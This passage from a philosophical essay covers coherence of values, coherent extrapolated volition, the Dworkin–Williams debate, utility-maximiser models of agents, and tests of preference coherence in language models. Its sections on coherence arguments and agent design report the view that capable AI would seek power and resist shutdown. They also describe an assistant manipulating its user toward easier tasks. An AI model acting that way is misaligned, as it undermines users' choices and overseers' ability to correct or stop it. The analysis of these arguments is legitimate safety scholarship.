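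Smith's best reply is that a person is plainly incoherent when she doesn't want something she believes she would want if her desires were fully coherent. Strandberg objects that this is a different kind of coherence, between a belief and a desire, and that it can conflict with coherence among desires. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that she would want to be a lawyer if all her desires were coherent. If she came to want it, her desires would match her belief but might fit one another less well.

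A different kind of realist could explain agreement more simply. If there are facts about what people have reason to do, then people who knew all the facts would know those too, and would agree about them just as they agree about the number of stars on a flag. Smith can't give this explanation, because on his account the facts about reasons consist in what fully rational people would agree in wanting.

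### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky extended a similar hope to humanity as a whole. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. In his simplest example, someone picks box A because she thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is actually in box B, her extrapolated choice is box B.

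Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that extrapolating human values would produce a coherent result. Yudkowsky had described those values as a jumble that evolution left behind, and Dai asked why anyone should expect a jumble to cohere. He also suggested that extrapolation might leave nothing. Others worried that the result would depend on accidents, such as a person's mood when she first heard an argument.

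Yudkowsky answered that the system should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't. His defenders add that nobody's preferences are wholly incoherent, since even a person who claims to have such preferences will refuse to hand over her savings. They also say that if reflection could lead to many different outcomes, most of them might still be far better than the present. This is a sensible defence of the proposal as a way to get a good result, but it means giving up the idea that there is one thing humanity would want on reflection.

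The box is also an unusually easy case, because the person's goal is clear and she is wrong only about where the diamond is. A realist may hope that people who knew more would discover moral facts in the same way. On an anti-realist view, some fully informed people may still want different things, and there may be nothing left for them to discover.

### What reflection can lose

A person stops reflecting when she no longer wants to change her values. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that she makes this judgement with the values she has by then, so if she has lost something important along the way, she may be unable to notice. Its example is someone trying to balance the preservation of human cultures against individual freedom. She could finish this complicated task at once by ceasing to care about one of them, and she would then be unlikely to start caring about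 it again.

Williams took regret as a sign that a desire had survived a decision against it. Someone who has entirely stopped caring about a culture won't regret its disappearance, so her lack of regret doesn't show that she lost nothing. Mistaken beliefs are easier to catch. For example, a driver who wrongly stops believing that a bridge is closed will find out when she gets there. A realist might say that meeting people from the culture could likewise correct the person who stopped caring about it, by letting her see again what was good about it, but this depends on her still being willing to look.

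One safeguard is to stay close to the starting point, which the measure of faithfulness in Beisbart and colleagues' model favors. Another suggestion, that reflection should never make a person's morality simpler, is too strict, because someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races would be right to simplify her morality by applying the same rules to everyone. A realist can say that the distinction she gave up never mattered, while an anti-realist can say that it served nothing else she cared about or that it offended her sense of fairness. In either case, she needs a reason to drop the distinction other than making her values tidier.

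She also needs to be clear about how tidy she wants her values to be. Levine asked about 60 students and colleagues to draw their moral views as networks of connected ideas, and only one produced a network he could summarise concisely. He thinks a large, loosely organised network is a sign of maturity, because people who listen to others keep taking on ideas that don't fit a simple scheme. Someone who thinks one should never lie and never eat meat, and sees no connection between the two, hasn't contradicted herself. A person can therefore remove every contradiction from her values and still leave many unconnected. The loss of the forests in the computer model came from preferring fewer principles, and consistency didn't require it.

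### Liberty and equality

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that people could remove at least one conflict of values, the one Isaiah Berlin saw between liberty and equality, without losing anything they should want to keep. Berlin illustrated this conflict by saying that complete liberty for the wolves means death for the lambs. At a 1998 conference in New York on Berlin's work, Dworkin argued against Berlin's view and Bernard Williams defended it. *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz, 2023) reconstructs their argument from their remarks there and their other writings.

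Dworkin agreed that liberty conflicts with equality if liberty means being free to do whatever one wants without interference, but he denied that anyone has to understand it that way. He argued that because people "can't conduct a DNA analysis of liberty", they should ask which conception of it is most attractive. He proposed that a person's liberty is only the part of her freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict. It consists of rights, such as free speech and due process, that everyone has equally. On this view, a measure that makes people more equal may reduce someone's freedom, but it reduces her liberty only if it violates one of her rights.

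Dworkin had two reasons for preferring this conception. If liberty and equality conflict, a government will sometimes wrong some of its citizens whatever it does, and he thought this unacceptable. He also thought it valuable in itself for our concepts to fit together. He conceded that an individual's personal values may conflict tragically, but hoped that political values would not. In his view, anyone who says that two values conflict has to show that the conflicting conceptions of them are the best available.

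Williams doubted that reflection could, in general, remove the inconsistencies among human values. He thought that people everywhere have certain needs, that any society will develop values to meet them, and that some of these values will conflict. Dworkin could reply that this doesn't settle whether liberty and equality conflict.

Williams's other objection is stronger. People have a concept of liberty because they mind when others stop them from doing what they want. It is hard to imagine someone pursuing a goal without minding such interference at all. Redefining "liberty" won't change what people mind. If the new concept no longer reflects that concern, people have made their concepts consistent, but their concept of liberty no longer serves its purpose. Winter (2015) similarly objects in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes* that by putting coherence first, Dworkin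 risks neglecting what people care about in these values.

Suppose a government closes all private schools to give children a more equal start. Some parents had wanted to send their children to one. If they had no right to do so, on Dworkin's conception they have lost some freedom but no liberty. Williams would say they have lost liberty even if the government was right to close the schools. According to Queloz, Williams thought this mattered because the parents need a way to express what they have lost, and those who won the vote must be able to acknowledge that loss if they want the parents to accept the result and go on living with them as fellow citizens.

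A defender of Dworkin can answer that we can still call the loss a loss of "freedom", so nobody has to deny it. That is true, but the parents then face a conflict between freedom and equality instead of one between liberty and equality, and they are no better off. Dworkin's definition makes a difference only if a loss of mere freedom gives them no serious complaint, which is the point in dispute. His defender can also say that the origin of a concern doesn't justify it, but Williams was relying on a concern that people still have, whatever its history.

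In *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* (2024), Queloz describes a more general version of the same danger. Someone who assumes that real obligations never conflict will conclude, whenever she does the right thing, that nobody has a moral complaint against her and that any harm to others is only a harm to their interests. Her view is consistent and leaves her with an easy conscience, but she may have overlooked a wrong.

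Dworkin and Williams also disagree about what should serve as evidence. Dworkin tests a conception of liberty by whether it is attractive and supports a person's other values, so a poor fit counts against it. Williams tests it by whether it serves the concerns that gave people a use for the concept, and those concerns may conflict however carefully anyone thinks about them. A realist doesn't have to side with Dworkin, because it can be true that two things each have a claim on someone who can't satisfy both, as Foot's example of the two dinner engagements showed.

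A person can also have consistent preferences without accepting Dworkin's definition. The woman with three job offers ranked them while recognizing that pay and family time sometimes compete. Similarly, a voter who cares about both freedom and equality can decide that equality matters more in this case, support closing the schools, and still tell the parents that they have lost something they were right to value.

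## Modelling an agent with human-like values as a utility maximiser

The voter who supports closing the private schools has weighed freedom against equality and acted on the result. Economists often go further and describe such a person as maximising a utility function, and AI researchers often describe machines in the same way. The description can mean any of four things:

- Some utility function fits what the agent has done.
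- A fairly simple utility function predicts what it will do next.
- The agent would come to act on a single utility function if it became capable enough.
- The agent ought to have one.

People can easily confuse these claims, especially by treating a function that fits some behaviour as an explanation of it.

### Fits that rule nothing out

Even Mr. S., who paid $75 to go round in a circle of three jobs, can be modelled as a utility maximiser if we count everything that happened to him that afternoon as the outcome, and not just the job he ended up with. His choices maximise a utility function that assigns 1 to "moved from assistant to associate to full professor and back again, and paid $75", and 0 to every other possible afternoon.

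Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of construction to argue that we learn nothing about an agent's goals from knowing only that it maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour fits a function that rates that history above all others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this is true even of an "agent" that does nothing.

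Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can still be violated, because they cover preferences between all gambles, including those that nobody ever offers. If we knew how Mr. S. would choose between any two gambles over whole afternoons, we might find that his choices break the axioms. But one afternoon shows only how he responded to the offers he got.

John Broome saw a similar danger in how philosophers describe outcomes. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice can answer that staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down the mountains, so there are really four outcomes, which he ranks like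 this:

1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home after turning down the mountains

This may be a fair account of Maurice. But if every difference between two situations creates a new outcome, nobody's choices can form a circle, so transitivity rules out no choices. Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Whether someone's preferences are consistent then depends partly on what it is reasonable to care about. Gustafsson relied on such a judgement when he let the mother care about a fair coin toss but didn't let Mr. S. care about keeping his resolutions.

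### When a utility function is informative

A utility function is informative if some behaviour would count against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence fits perfectly, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper decide what to order for next week. A function that gives apples a higher utility than oranges does help, and the shopkeeper could find out that it was wrong.

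To get useful predictions, we therefore have to limit in advance what the utility can depend on. Many AI methods assume that the utility of a whole course of events is a sum of rewards:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the agent's situation at each step and a is what it does. Defining the function over s and a makes it much easier to learn, but it handles some human values badly. Giving a friend £10 may keep a promise made yesterday, or it may just be generous. The reward can reflect the difference only if s includes the promise. We could include the whole past in s, but then the function could again fit almost anything.

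People also don't make the same choice every time. AI researchers usually allow for this with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × the option's expected utility).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses what is better for her. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 2, she chooses tea 88% of the time, and as β increases further she almost always does.

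The formula treats departures from the best choice as random slips, which become rarer as the loss of utility grows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that these departures are systematic. For example, someone who regularly chooses the safer of two bets but regularly puts a higher price on the riskier one isn't just slipping at random. A single function may still predict behaviour well in a narrow task. The Dutch adults who divided a budget between two accounts were consistent enough for a utility function to describe most of them fairly closely, but that function wouldn't predict how they would weigh liberty against equality.

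### Separating values from errors

Suppose a woman chooses tea on 88 mornings out of 100. The formula allows several explanations.

| Explanation | Utility of tea | Utility of coffee | β | Tea chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea better and sometimes slips | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| She likes tea only slightly better but chooses more carefully | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 88% |
| She likes coffee better and tends to choose what she likes less | 0 | 1 | −2 | 88% |

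We could not distinguish the explanations using any record of these choices, because the prediction depends only on β times the difference in utility, which is 2 in every row.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is general. They treated behaviour as the result of an agent's values and the procedure it uses to turn those values into choices. If we can assume any procedure, any values can fit any behaviour. The woman may even have no values and simply be following a habit.

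Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it, favouring simpler models can't rule out the possibility that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The table suggests why. Reversing both the utilities and the sign of β turns the sensible explanation into the absurd one and hardly makes it more complicated.

Asking the woman what she likes doesn't solve the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she consistently acted against her preferences, she might say that she liked tea when she liked coffee. We wouldn't believe this about a normal person, but only because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want and mostly mean what they say. Nielsen and Rehbeck made a similar assumption when they treated a choice as a mistake if the person changed it after seeing that it broke a rule she accepted.

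The explanations are equally good for predicting what the woman will drink. But the difference between them matters for a machine that is supposed to help her, because it should bring her whichever she likes, tea or coffee.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a stronger assumption, resource rationality, which says that people's mistakes come from sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. If a chess player with ten seconds left misses a checkmate, we can infer that she wanted to win but didn't have time to find it. A lack of time doesn't explain why someone would choose the drink they like less on most mornings for a year, so it becomes much less plausible that those choices are mistakes. The approach also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought.

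Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Their caution seems right, because the assumption helps most when the person's goal is clear and she pursues it badly. The woman deciding whether to have a child could think for years and change her mind several times. We can't tell from a model of limited thinking time whether each change corrected a mistake or was a change in her values.

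### Whether capable agents would become maximisers

Some writers on AI argue that advanced agents will become utility maximisers whatever they are like at first. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some way it cares about, and no better off in any other way. The argument goes:

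1. According to certain "coherence theorems", an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

If this is right, an advanced agent could start with human-like values but couldn't leave them as unsettled as people do. It would have to settle how much liberty it would trade for a given amount of equality, or how it weighs a legal career against a musical one. Writers who accept the argument often add that such an agent would probably seek power and resist being switched off, since both would help it achieve most goals.

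In 2023, Elliott Thornley argued that the first premise is false because there are no such theorems. He went through the results people usually cite.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Savage's | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | They have nothing to do with dominated strategies |
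| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent credences allow a set of bets that is sure to lose | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It has nothing to do with preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy that isn't dominated maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

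Money-pump arguments do involve dominated strategies, but their assumptions are debatable. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid money pumps by following Thornley's rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

Shah replied by proving a small coherence theorem. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any situation to any other, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move. If no round trip ever costs the agent money overall, and it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Mr. S. fails this test because he pays $25 for each of his three moves.

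The theorem assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Shah acknowledged this but pointed out that people rarely list every assumption when they summarise a theorem in English. Thornley answered that the theorem excludes only circular preferences, and that an agent can avoid these without being a utility maximiser. They came to agree about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Failing to mention completeness seems serious if the agent is supposed to have human-like values, since completeness is probably the axiom that thoughtful people have most reason to break.

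The second premise is also doubtful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many utility functions are too hard to maximise. Suppose someone prefers one road network to another if a salesperson could visit every town on it within a certain distance. To find out which of two large networks she prefers, she might have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara, who showed that for a large class of utility functions, an agent with realistic computing power can't both obey the axioms and come close to maximising the function.

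A defender of the argument can plausibly reply that a more capable agent will waste less, and so will come closer to maximising. But this doesn't imply that the agent will fill the gaps in its preferences, because Thornley's rule can keep those gaps from making it waste anything.

Even if the conclusion is true, an agent we can represent as maximising a utility function need not have goals in any ordinary sense, because we can represent Mr. S.'s expensive afternoon that way too. Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's argument for this is sound, but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and having goals.

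Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her title suggests a tendency, which is easier to defend than a logical guarantee. An agent that wants money and keeps losing it by trading in circles has a reason to change its other preferences. But this agent already has a goal, and an agent that didn't care about anything it was losing would have no such reason. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will have goals, but he doesn't think coherence alone is enough to show this.

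### Alternatives to one utility function

If a single utility function is a poor model of human values, there are several other models. We can compare them using the woman whose two ways of weighting pay, interest and family time rank jobs A and B differently. A scores 6.6 and B scores 6.3 when pay counts most, but B scores 6.6 and A scores 5.1 when interest counts most. Suppose she has one of these jobs and gets an offer for the other.

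| Model | She has A and can have B | She has B and can have A |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function that averages the weightings | She swaps | She stays |
| A set containing both functions | She may swap or stay | She may swap or stay |
| A committee whose members can each veto a change | She stays | She stays |
| One averaged function and little time to think | She usually swaps | She usually stays |

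A set of functions describes her gaps accurately but predicts less, because it allows her to take either job.

The committee model treats her as several sub-agents, each with its own utility function. John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of agents, suggested in 2019 that an agent with gaps might work like this, accepting a change only if every member agrees. Here, there is one member for each weighting. Unlike the set of functions, the model predicts that she will keep whichever job she has. It also predicts that she won't trade the better version of A for B and then B for the worse version of A, because the member who cares most about pay vetoes the first trade.

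But the committee may do badly if its members never make deals. In the swap from A to B, the member who cares most about pay loses 0.3 points and the other gains 1.5. Suppose that in a second change, such as taking well-paid but dull weekend work, the first member would gain 1.5 points and the other would lose 0.3. Each member would veto the change in which they lose points if it were offered alone. But if points add up across the two changes, accepting both would leave each member 1.2 points better off. Wentworth argued in 2023 that committees have a reason to make such deals, and that this pushes them towards acting like a single maximiser. He seems right about changes that the members can foresee. But several deals may benefit both members, so the woman's original values may not determine which maximiser she comes to resemble.

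The committee's rules matter too. If her committee had one member each for pay, interest and family time, and decided by majority vote, it would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Models of limited thinking explain why the woman might overlook the better job when she is in a hurry, but not why she might still be unable to rank the jobs after a year of thought. A good model of most people would probably need to include both limited thinking and gaps in preferences.

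All these models start from preferences, which may be the wrong starting point. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and use preferences as a substitute. The review drew its sample from work citing four influential papers, several of them about training AI on human comparisons, so the sample probably leans towards preferences. Still, substituting preferences for values loses information. If the woman chooses job A, her choice doesn't show whether she wanted money for its own sake or was afraid of debt, and she might choose differently once her debts were paid.

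Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which they call "Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide". A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, combines these evaluations as far as she can, and then decides, even if some options remain unranked. The model fits the woman well, because she easily scored the jobs for pay, interest and family time but had difficulty combining the scores. But it has so many adjustable parts that it could fit almost any decision unless researchers can measure the stages separately.

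#### Whether to build an agent with one

Designers could give a machine a complete ranking of options even if the people it serves don't have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons not to. The first is that the ranking wouldn't faithfully represent those people's preferences. If a woman can't rank being a lawyer against being a clarinettist, a machine that can rank them might steer her towards one career before she has formed a preference.

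Their other reason is safety. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for an easy task and 6 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total. If its user is about to give it the hard task, it has a reason to talk her into assigning the easy one instead. They propose an assistant that ranks the ways of carrying out any given instructions but can't rank outcomes that involve different instructions. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which task it got. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps in ranking into large systems.

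Benavoli and colleagues consider a machine that has to learn from a person's choices what she wants. They prove that when she sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will reliably stay under her supervision only if it explicitly allows for uncertainty about her utility function. They also propose that the machine give obeying shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other task. As with the father who put family time before pay, no single utility function could represent such a machine's preferences, but its designers would have good reasons to give it those preferences.

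Given these reasons, a machine's designers needn't regard every departure from expected utility theory as a defect. But the reasons are about what is useful or safe for people, so they don't show that having a single utility function would be irrational.

### Tests on language models

Language models are AI systems that learn to predict text, most of it written by people. They may have learned something like human values, or only how people talk about values. Researchers can ask them far more questions than any person would answer, which makes it convenient to look for a utility function in them.

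In February 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that existing language models had coherent preferences, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika's team repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of statements about the world, on topics such as politics, personal finances or animals. The choices were largely transitive, and a utility function represented them well.

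#### Seven versions of one option

Ajayi and colleagues doubted that fitting a function to a fixed list of options was a hard enough test. Someone who prefers job A to job B should also prefer A with a pay rise to B. The researchers therefore took statements from the earlier study and varied one feature of each over seven steps, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. For example, a series about a new hospital might run from one that barely functions to one that is excellent.

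Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the series, each made up of seven versions of one statement. The researchers revised some of them and used another model, GPT-5.5, to check that the versions were in the right order. They kept 100 of the 146 series. They paired every version with the same 30 comparison statements and asked each model 20 times per pair which statement it preferred, reversing the order of the options half the time. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each version in one series over one comparison statement, and it counts as consistent if it never falls from one version to the next.

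Their main results come from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in the first half of 2026. They tested each size with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The table also shows how often choices had a statistically reliable upward trend over the seven steps.

| Model | Consistent curves, no reasoning | Consistent curves, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
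|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning made all three models more consistent, but the mid-sized one did better than the largest. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply rise with scale. They add that companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

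The benefit of reasoning is also less clear in other models. Reasoning raised the share of consistent curves by about four percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and two for Nvidia's 2026 model Nemotron-3-Super, but lowered it by about nine for GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from 2025.

The measure is so strict that a single different answer out of the 140 behind a curve can make the curve fail. If a model chose one version of the hospital 20 times out of 20 and a better version 19 times out of 20, its curve would fail even though it clearly favoured both versions over the alternative. Its preferences would be circular only if it usually chose the worse version and usually rejected the better one. The share of failed curves therefore overstates how often these models have circular preferences.

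The measure is also lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always rejected the hospital, whether it was good or bad, would count as perfectly consistent. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning increased the share of consistent curves but reduced the share with an upward trend, so some of the improvement may come from curves that became flat.

The models also had to choose one of two options every time. If they had something like a gap in their preferences and answered arbitrarily as a result, some curves would fail without any circular preferences. Some of the failures are harder to explain this way, because the models nearly always chose the better of two versions of the same statement when they compared them directly. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 did so at least 95% of the time.

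Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether a simple formula could predict choices they hadn't used to fit it. The formula used only the step and the comparison statement. Given one trial in which a model chose the varied statement and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned a higher probability of choosing that statement to the first trial about 92% of the time, on average across all the models. When they shuffled the steps, this fell to 66%. A simple utility-like model can therefore predict most of these choices even though they aren't fully consistent.

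They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, since the models' answers were least consistent about religion and personal freedom. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because the experiment had only one series about religion and three about personal freedom.

#### Rankings that depend on the order of the options

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five language models from 2025 rank moral wrongs consistently: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Between January and April 2026, they asked each model to judge which of two wrongs was worse, with reasoning switched off. The wrongs fell into seven kinds, such as causing physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Each model judged all 21 pairs of kinds in six sets of examples. It judged each set twice, with the order within each pair reversed the second time.

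The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of asking the same question many times. In 36 of the 60 sets of judgements, a single ranking agreed with the more probable answer for every pair. In just 8 sets, the answer that fitted the ranking had a probability of at least 90% for every pair, and 6 of those sets came from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. There are 2²¹ ways to answer 21 two-option questions, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking of seven things, so a model that answered at random would produce a ranking about once in 416 sets.

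The instability is a more serious problem. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the way the judgements failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs, but second least bad when the pairs were reversed. Some of the apparent rankings may even come from models choosing by position. If the researchers had listed the wrongs in the same order throughout, a model that always chose the first option would have produced a perfect ranking, and the opposite ranking when they reversed the pairs.

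Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more consistency in choices about money. In June 2026, they asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. The models ranged from 2024 versions of Llama and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, and none used reasoning. The models' choices were transitive in nearly every case, and all twelve were risk-averse.

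Buchanan and Foster summarise a model's attitude to risk with one number, *r*. They score an investment as its average return, minus *r* times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. Take one investment with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The scores are

0.05 − 0.0125*r* and 0.12 − 0.0544*r*,

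so a model should choose the riskier investment if *r* is below about 1.67. This is an informative use of a utility function, because estimating *r* from some choices yields predictions about others.

However, moving an option to a different position sometimes changed the value a model seemed to place on it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the original two could also change how strongly a model favoured one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster averaged the results from both orders before testing transitivity. Wasson and colleagues warn that such averaging can create consistency that isn't present in either order alone, so the near-perfect result may not describe how the models answer any particular question.

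Buchanan and Foster also changed one model's preferences by training it further. They chose its new attitudes to risk in advance, and its choices closely matched them. The consistency of a language model's choices may therefore depend as much on how its developers trained it as on the human values in the text it learned from.
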